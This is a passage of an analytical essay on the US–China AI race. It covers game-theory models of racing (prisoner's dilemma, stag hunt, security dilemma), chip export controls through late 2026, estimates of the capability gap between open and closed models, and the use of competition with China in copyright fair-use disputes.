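A close race is the most dangerous kind in the two-team case above, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this isn't always true. In its model, two countries learn about a technology over many rounds, and the one behind may catch up by luck. In each round a country can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A country that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, but its rival may have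 deployed a version by then.

If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard doesn't gamble. A race with a clear leader is then safer than a close one. If the countries are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it still has a chance, and may push the leader into taking risks too. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this second case to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck can win honestly, and those far behind have given up, but someone in between can win only by cutting a corner.

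This complicates the case for a large American lead. In the Armstrong model, a larger lead never adds risk, because the leader can always lower its precautions just enough to stay in front. But if the laggard can act first, a lead that leaves China capable but desperate could be worse than no lead. A much larger lead or a less frightened China would avoid the problem.

In the same model, safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a powerful system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and both countries leave it alone for that reason. Engineers then reduce the chance to 15%, and one country decides the system is worth deploying. Although the system is safer, the world is in more danger because someone is now using it. Further improvements eventually bring the total risk back down, and they do so sooner between hostile countries because those countries were already more willing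 to deploy. Greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and security dilemma

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't decline to race. Countries might be able to, and whether they would want to depends on their payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, shows how one change in the payoffs produces a different kind of game.

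Suppose two countries can each build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds it safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If there is a disaster, each loses 9. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

With a 5% chance of disaster, the average payoffs look like this, with country A's first in each cell:

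| 5% risk | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| A builds | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B holds back (0.5 instead of 0) or builds (−0.45 instead of −1.4). B reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −0.45 each, when they could both have had 0 by holding back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

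With a 20% chance of disaster, the payoffs change:

| 20% risk | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A still does better by building if B builds, but it now does better by holding back if B holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one much better than the other, and the two sides need to trust each other to reach the better one. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the risk of disaster were 50%, an 11% chance would be enough.

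The situation changes from one game to the other when the risk of disaster is 10%, because a disaster here is nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks a disaster is 99 times as bad would put the threshold at 1%. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much the countries need to trust each other.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that two countries can get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. Their basic model depends heavily on the assumption that one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, and that each chooses only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. If nobody can prevent AGI, holding back gives a country less protection.

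Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. A rival that saw such a system coming would then have reason to attack the data centers first. Losing control of the system would be the worst kind of technological failure. Even without an attack or a loss of control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy. These dangers grow with the prize, so a larger prize doesn't necessarily make racing more attractive.

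This argument's weak point is that governments have to believe it. The first table still applies to a leader who expects a decisive strategic advantage but puts the risk of disaster at 2%. It may also apply to one who hopes superintelligence will cure aging in time to save his own life, a possibility that a commenter raises under the LessWrong post.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a rough idea of how bad a catastrophe must look before governments change course. Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. The paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to stop only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each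 would stop even if the other carried on. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's payoff, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A country that believes it is in a land grab must therefore expect a worse catastrophe before it will stop.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also conclude that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, but for a different reason. They say a race needs a resource that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are nearly the reverse, because many people can use one at once and OpenAI can refuse Chinese users. In their stag hunt, the stag is shared commercial benefit and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes.

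AI models are easy to share, but this doesn't settle whether one country's gain is another's loss. Two countries can use the same atomic bomb design at once, and each would still rather be the only one to have it. The case for sharing is strongest in medicine, science and consumer products, where China's gain does the United States little harm, and weakest in weapons, where being ahead is what matters.

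Two countries can also be in a stag hunt without knowing it. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself and this threatens its neighbors, who arm in turn. As Abraham and colleagues note, the dilemma is worst when others can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is a serious problem with AI because the same data center can serve hospitals or train a military system.

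Suppose both countries put the risk of disaster at 20%, but A wrongly believes that B puts it at 5%. A then thinks it is playing this game:

| What A believes | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, 0.5 |
| A builds | −1.0, −1.4 | −1.8, −0.45 |

A believes B will build whatever happens, so A builds too. B sees A building and does the same. Each takes the other's behavior as proof that it was right, and both end up at −1.8 even though neither wanted to race.

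### Racing when there is no race

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks many people confuse what competitors are doing with what it is in their interest to do. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) gives the example of champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. However hard they play, it isn't a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, several companies building AI as fast as they can doesn't show that going fast is good for them.

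People use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and to dismiss coordination on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both arguments depend on the incentives forming a race, so showing that people are racing isn't enough to support either one.

A rival's decision to build AI is not always a reason to build it too. In the stag hunt it is, even if the rival is making a mistake. But in Grace's other image, several cities are each dragging a wooden horse through the gates in case their enemies get a better one, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city has no reason to want one just because other cities have taken one in.

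The two images correspond to different assumptions about disasters. In the tables above, only the winner's system can go wrong, so a second attempt adds no danger. If each attempt carried its own 20% risk, the total risk from two attempts would be 36%. A would then do better to stay out even if B went ahead, getting about −2.6 instead of −3.2. The case for joining in therefore depends largely on whether the first superintelligence would stop all the others, as believers in a decisive advantage expect.

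### Where the models go wrong

Most of these games offer one prize at the end, but AI companies make money during the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many steps, and at each step the teams share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. A team that cuts corners on safety moves faster and so earns more immediately, even if it never wins. But a team that has earned income throughout the race loses less if someone else finishes first, which should reduce its enmity toward its rivals.

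A single-round game also leaves no time to react, whereas real governments can slow down a little, watch what the other side does and speed up again if necessary. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation becomes possible in some versions of the game once the risk of catastrophe builds up over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as Gan summarizes it, firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

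Treating each country as a single player may be the largest simplification. The United States elects a president every four years, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that such domestic contests can pull a government away from its long-term interest. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the real competitors are companies, there are many more than two, and the pressure on an American company wouldn't end even if every Chinese one dropped out.

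The models' assumption that a disaster hurts all competitors equally can understate or overstate a developer's reason to be careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback that wipes out only its own gains, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. Other harms fall mainly on people outside the contest. For example, Stafford and colleagues mention that criminals have stolen cyberweapons developed by the US government, and these thefts put people around the world at risk. Developers have less reason to prevent harm of that kind than the assumption implies.

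Armstrong and colleagues also take each team's capability as given. Abraham and colleagues object that this leaves out the incentives to invest. A country that believes it is in a land grab will spend more on AI and take less care with it, and its rival will probably respond. If the extra spending cancels out, the lead doesn't change, but both countries reach the dangerous systems sooner.

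## Whether the United States and China are competing for the same thing

Race models assume that the competitors want the same prize. Most Americans who warn about losing to China assume this too, and they tend to think the prize is AGI or superintelligence. If China's government mainly wants something else, such as more productive factories, the United States may be accepting a risk of disaster to beat a rival with a different goal. The two countries could still compete hard over chips and customers, but that competition would give them much less reason to rush out a dangerous system.

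### What the two governments say they want

The American plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Dominance could mean owning the most capable model or having the most customers, and some of Trump's advisers have leaned toward customers. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction".

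The Biden administration had been more worried about AGI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in Washington began to think that AGI might come soon, that it might come suddenly, and that whoever had it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Trump's team kept the talk of a race with China but changed what counted as winning. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) points out that the White House now uses "superintelligence" as its word for AI. The word's appearance in a new regulation therefore doesn't show that officials expect a machine smarter than everyone.

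Xi has given both national advantage and practical use as reasons to develop AI. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told its members to concentrate on self-reliance and applications. The government's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the fullest statement of Chinese AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread the use of AI across Chinese industry, most urgently to lift the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

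People on both sides of the argument can cite the mention of AGI in China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something more modest than an American would.

Published plans can't rule out a secret crash program. But such a program would need a great deal of compute under one authority, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize compute. This is decent evidence against a state project. It is weaker evidence that China won't build AGI, because American companies assembled their own compute without their government centralizing it.

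### Export controls since 2022

Trade policy is better evidence of a contest than speeches, because export controls reduce American companies' sales. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia then produced the H800, a chip with reduced specifications that it could still sell there, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. In October 2023 the administration required exporters to get a license before selling controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it was buying, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Chinese companies could no longer get around the rule by ordering through foreign subsidiaries.

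In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended them to more types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. These were probably the most important additions, because they target China's ability to make its own chips. A month later the bureau issued a rule that also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

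Trump then went the other way on chips. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Until then, officials had reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", so an exporter could expect to be refused. Now they would judge each case on its merits, under several conditions:

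- The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance.
- Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.

Under the third condition, China could receive at most a third of the H200s going to the two countries. Officials wrote that they wanted to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. The government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

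A government that expected the first AGI to decide the competition would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that help it get there faster. The sales fit Sacks's goal better, since he has argued that it is preferable for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Anthropic and others who take the AGI race seriously have pressed for tighter controls, so the two sides disagree about what the United States and China are competing for, as well as about export policy.

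The latest rule, which the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026, moved back toward restriction. It targets Chinese companies' practice of renting American chips in foreign data centers, which let them use the chips without bringing them into China. Data centers abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also face new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

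Diplomacy affects the timing of the export controls. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. When Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The administration evidently values a trade truce enough to let some chips reach China.

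### Why China turns chips away

Chinese officials protest each new restriction. In October, the commerce ministry objected to an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

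China has refused many of the chips it was allowed to buy. The United States approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's government then restricted imports to make the country less dependent on American technology. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, so these companies had perhaps a tenth of what the United States allowed. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth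 of them in the previous quarter.

This is some of the best evidence that China's leaders are not rushing to build AGI. If they thought it was a year or two away and would decide the balance of power, they would take every chip on offer and worry about dependence later. Keeping the chips out makes sense if they expect decades of competition and want Chinese chipmakers to have reliable customers in the meantime. James says Chinese-made chips are already cornering the country's market.

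The evidence isn't conclusive. Chinese officials may distrust American hardware for security reasons, or they may be bargaining. According to James, most of each company's chip allowance has to stay outside the mainland, so Chinese companies could use those chips in data centers abroad, although the American rule from November makes that harder.

The two governments want the same thing with chips, which is not to depend on each other. A Chinese chip factory takes leverage away from the United States, though nothing physical, because Washington can't threaten to withhold chips that China makes for itself. In that respect the contest is close to zero-sum, although neither side needs to finish first.

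### How far apart the two countries are

Most recent measurements of the capability gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States, since the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337 on an index of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The newest Claude, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

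A figure like this depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will drop when the next strong open-weight model comes out. Comparing models on their release dates avoids this problem. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap appears to be shrinking, though this is only three models.

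Other measurements mostly give a larger gap:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Days since a closed model first matched the best open one | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Mozilla | September 1, 2026 | Scores on the same Epoch index | 5 points |
| Mozilla | September 2026 edition | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
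| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Its average gap of eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If eight points correspond to four months, the five-point gap in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) corresponds to about two and a half months. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox and campaigns for open AI, has a reason to favor small gaps, but these scores come from Epoch.

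Mozilla also used data on how long a task a model can finish, measured by the time the task takes a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may well not continue, particularly if open models are improving quickly because their developers learn from closed ones.

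The most worrying result for China comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The gap is 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, either on purpose or by accidentally including them in its training data. They can't easily do this with unpublished questions, so I expect the private benchmarks to be more accurate.

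These methods leave out American models that companies haven't released, as Raschka notes, and Chinese models whose weights are secret. They also don't show that China is ahead if the contest is to supply models that anyone can download. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, so Moonshot was about three months ahead of Amazon.

The American advantage in money is much larger. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses. But American companies together are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Government spending is small by comparison, at least in the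 United States, where the Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

American companies have far more money and chips than Chinese ones, but surprisingly, their models are only a few months ahead. Chinese developers may be more efficient, and distillation may also help them keep up. American companies are also buying the capacity to serve a very large number of users, which tests of a model's capability don't measure. If that capacity is what matters, as it would if the gains come from using AI throughout an economy, then the tests understate the American lead.

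### The case that China is running a different race

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers are racing on measures other than raw capability. Transformer quotes him as naming "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Chinese companies try to get more out of each chip, get more businesses using AI, and build it into robots and other machines. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, attributes this to both constraints on the industry and the government's priorities.

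Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says that betting everything on ever more compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China does have a strong industrial base, a lot of industry-specific data and plenty of mid-level engineers, which are the strengths Jeffrey Ding would look for in a country that hopes to gain from spreading a technology widely. If China focused on spreading AI this way, it would still be a serious economic competitor, but that wouldn't be a reason for the United States to hurry toward superintelligence.

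Many Chinese scientists also disagree with the leading American companies about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all stated AGI as an ambition, which counts against the view that China and the United States are competing for different things. Transformer responds that these companies invest a fraction of what Western labs do, but this is weak evidence about their aims. A company with few chips will spend little whatever it hopes to build, and DeepSeek came close to the frontier on a small budget. Zhu and Yao also lend the view little support, since they want AGI too and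 disagree only about how to reach it.

The measurements above also count against the idea that China is running a different race. Chinese models trail the American frontier by a few months on the same tests of general ability, so they can't be on a very different path. A company that wants the best coding assistant for purely commercial reasons ends up building much the same system as a company that wants AGI. So the case for a different race is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies.

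The Chinese government's goals could also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that since 2017 China's AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how advanced the leadership thought China was and how well the economy was doing. If the present policy is partly a response to a shortage of chips, it might change if China had plenty of them. An American hawk can reasonably argue that it would be foolish to count on China's aims staying modest.

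But planning for a Chinese dash to AGI could help cause one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, calls the story of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it may be false now and become true when people act on it. The last stag hunt table shows this mistake, where a country that would otherwise have held back decides to build because it misjudges its rival.

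*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes the pressure felt by one engineer in a Chinese lab. Liu Shengyu writes the low-level code that makes DeepSeek's models run fast, and he expects AI to do this work as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because, if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and his career would end anyway. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

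Liu's post is one engineer's opinion and concerns companies more than countries, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only Americans think in terms of a race. Liu is motivated partly by fear that an American company will keep the best AI for itself, shutting him out of the same prize that the land grab framing describes.

### Other countries

The November rule shows how dependence on the two leaders can affect other countries. The Commerce Department decided that chips were likely to leak from Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, so companies there must now wait for a license from Washington, even if they have done nothing wrong.

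The Gulf states have energy and capital for data centers, but they need American permission to buy the best chips. India has a huge number of users and engineers, but it also imports its advanced chips. Europe is in a slightly stronger position because the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, though this also exposes it to American pressure. According to ABC News, US senators have proposed forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

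Open-weight models reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, because it can keep running a model it has downloaded even if relations with the supplier turn bad. The best of these models are Chinese. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, ask whether China can use them to win influence in Southeast Asia and beyond. Here the United States and China are competing for the same customers, but a customer can use both countries' models, switch between them, or use neither. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that sought independence, which it could gain without beating anyone. The consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

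### How the race story took hold in Washington

American companies began using talk of a race with China to their advantage almost immediately. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

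Transformer reports that in 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and with many members from industry, warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials who prepared the 2022 export controls.

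Companies that sold AI to the military gave similar warnings. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion over the same years. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War".

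The story of a race with China is suspicious because people have used it to support so many different policies. Anthropic's Amodei argues that the United States must deny China chips to stay ahead, while Nvidia argues that the United States wins by selling its technology around the world. Others have cited China to argue against state AI laws. When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright on training data. If competition with China can be used to argue both for selling chips and for withholding them, it gives little reason to choose either policy.

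Many of these people are presumably sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, then started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers. He may have started the fund because he believed what he wrote. Export controls also don't fit the theory that companies invented the race to make money very well, because they have reduced Nvidia's sales.

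Transformer has connections of its own, which it discloses in the article. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Before the name change, the foundation supported two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy, and it gave $30 million to OpenAI. These ties don't undermine the article's history, which criticizes the foundation's grantees along with everyone else.

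### DeepSeek as seen by officials and enthusiasts

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied how people in both countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. They compared US government documents, articles on the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They focused on the themes of sovereignty, scale and openness.

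The four groups described the chips behind R1 differently. American officials treated them as a chokepoint that was failing. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet treated the same chips as proof that the American blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen enough to erase nearly $600 billion of the company's value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu were pleased with DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

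Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race sustains itself. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite the results as proof of the race. The American response to R1 is an example. The model seemed to need far less compute than people had assumed its American rivals used, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centers faster. They might instead have doubted that they needed so many. If R1 had failed, they might have argued that the controls were working and the country should have more of them.

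Chinese state media also describe AI as a race, and seem to object to that description mainly when Americans use it. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China in the lead. By July 2026, *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, was criticizing Western analysts for calling the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and attributed the phrase to a Cold War mentality.

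The study is limited to one model over a few months, and people who discuss chips on Reddit and Zhihu are hardly typical of the American or Chinese public. Zhihu operates under Chinese censorship, so what its users leave out may not reflect what they think. Xinhuanet, a news site, is an imperfect match for American government documents.

Liu and Widder go further than this evidence allows when they deny that the race is a fact the commentary describes. A study of what people say can show that officials would have called for the same policies either way, but not whether those policies were right. China might have gone faster with unlimited chips, and we can't tell from R1's success how much faster.

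Talk of dominance has consequences in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about global dominance and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

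## Loosening copyright to keep up with a rival

American AI companies have cited competition with China in asking for free use of other people's writing, music and pictures, and the US government now supports them in court. The companies argue that Chinese developers take the same material without asking, so American developers would fall behind if they had to get permission or pay.

Developers do need a great deal of data, and American ones face a larger legal risk than Chinese ones. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the United States would lose its lead if its developers paid for data.

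### How the argument became policy

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made the argument in *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition* in January 2025. Copyright owners then had 38 open cases against AI developers, seeking money, the destruction of datasets and the retraining of models. The foundation warned of irreparable harm to American AI and wrote that China would lead the world in AI if the United States did not, which frames AI as a land grab with only two possible owners.

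OpenAI took the argument to the White House two months later, in its proposals for the AI Action Plan. TechSpot reported that the company presented free training on copyrighted work as essential to keeping America's lead over China. Trump agreed when he launched the plan in July, saying that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every book and article, and that China wasn't paying for them.

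Hwang and Levine go further and call the lawsuits an existential threat to AI companies (*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, 2025). They expect damages large enough to bankrupt many developers, and they warn that others may move to countries with looser laws, such as Japan, Singapore and Israel. Levine works at the foundation that published the January paper, and Hwang is the top lawyer at the newsletter company Substack.

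Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* adds that strict enforcement could backfire on creators. If it helped Chinese companies win the world market, China's looser attitude to creative property could become the global norm. That is possible, but a French company can rent a Chinese model without changing French copyright law.

By 2026 the argument was official policy. In March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that described training on copyrighted material as lawful. According to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026), the White House left the final decision to the courts and advised Congress not to interfere. Under the framework, Congress could help creators license their work as a group but shouldn't decide when developers need a license.

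On September 1 the Justice Department intervened in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warns that rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry "threaten national security" and help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, and the judge doesn't have to follow the statement.

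The department's claim is weaker than Hwang and Levine's. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether developers could afford or arrange licenses. It argues only that paid licensing would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage to rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property, whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. Almost any cost that foreign rivals avoid, including taxes and safety testing, would have the same effects.

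The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, disagreed. In May 2025 it concluded that whether training is lawful depends on where the copies came from and whether the model's output competes with the originals. The next day, the administration told the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, that it was removing her. Its motive is disputed, and courts have so far let her keep working while she challenges the removal.

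### What American courts have decided

The legal question is whether training counts as fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some uses of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. As Shimel points out, competition with China isn't one of them, though judges can consider a use's benefits to the public.

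In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other, for very different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, comparing it to a person learning from books. But he would not excuse Anthropic's alleged downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries. The company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026.

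In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", because a model that can write endless books could flood the market for human ones. He called the warning that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". He reasoned that if the works are as necessary as the companies claim, companies that expect to earn billions will find a way to pay for them.

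The Justice Department rejects the flooding theory, arguing that training shows nothing to the public and that a new text harms a copyright owner only if it closely resembles the old one. The department gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed him money for her own books. But the example doesn't address Chhabria's concern about volume, because Didion wrote a book every few years and he was worried about a machine that can produce thousands in a day.

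On September 29, 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a search tool for lawyers. Ross trained the tool on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several graded answers (Brinsa 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Contractors wrote many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. The court held that Ross had unlawfully copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross could have written its questions from ten million freely available court opinions but used the headnotes because they were easier, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

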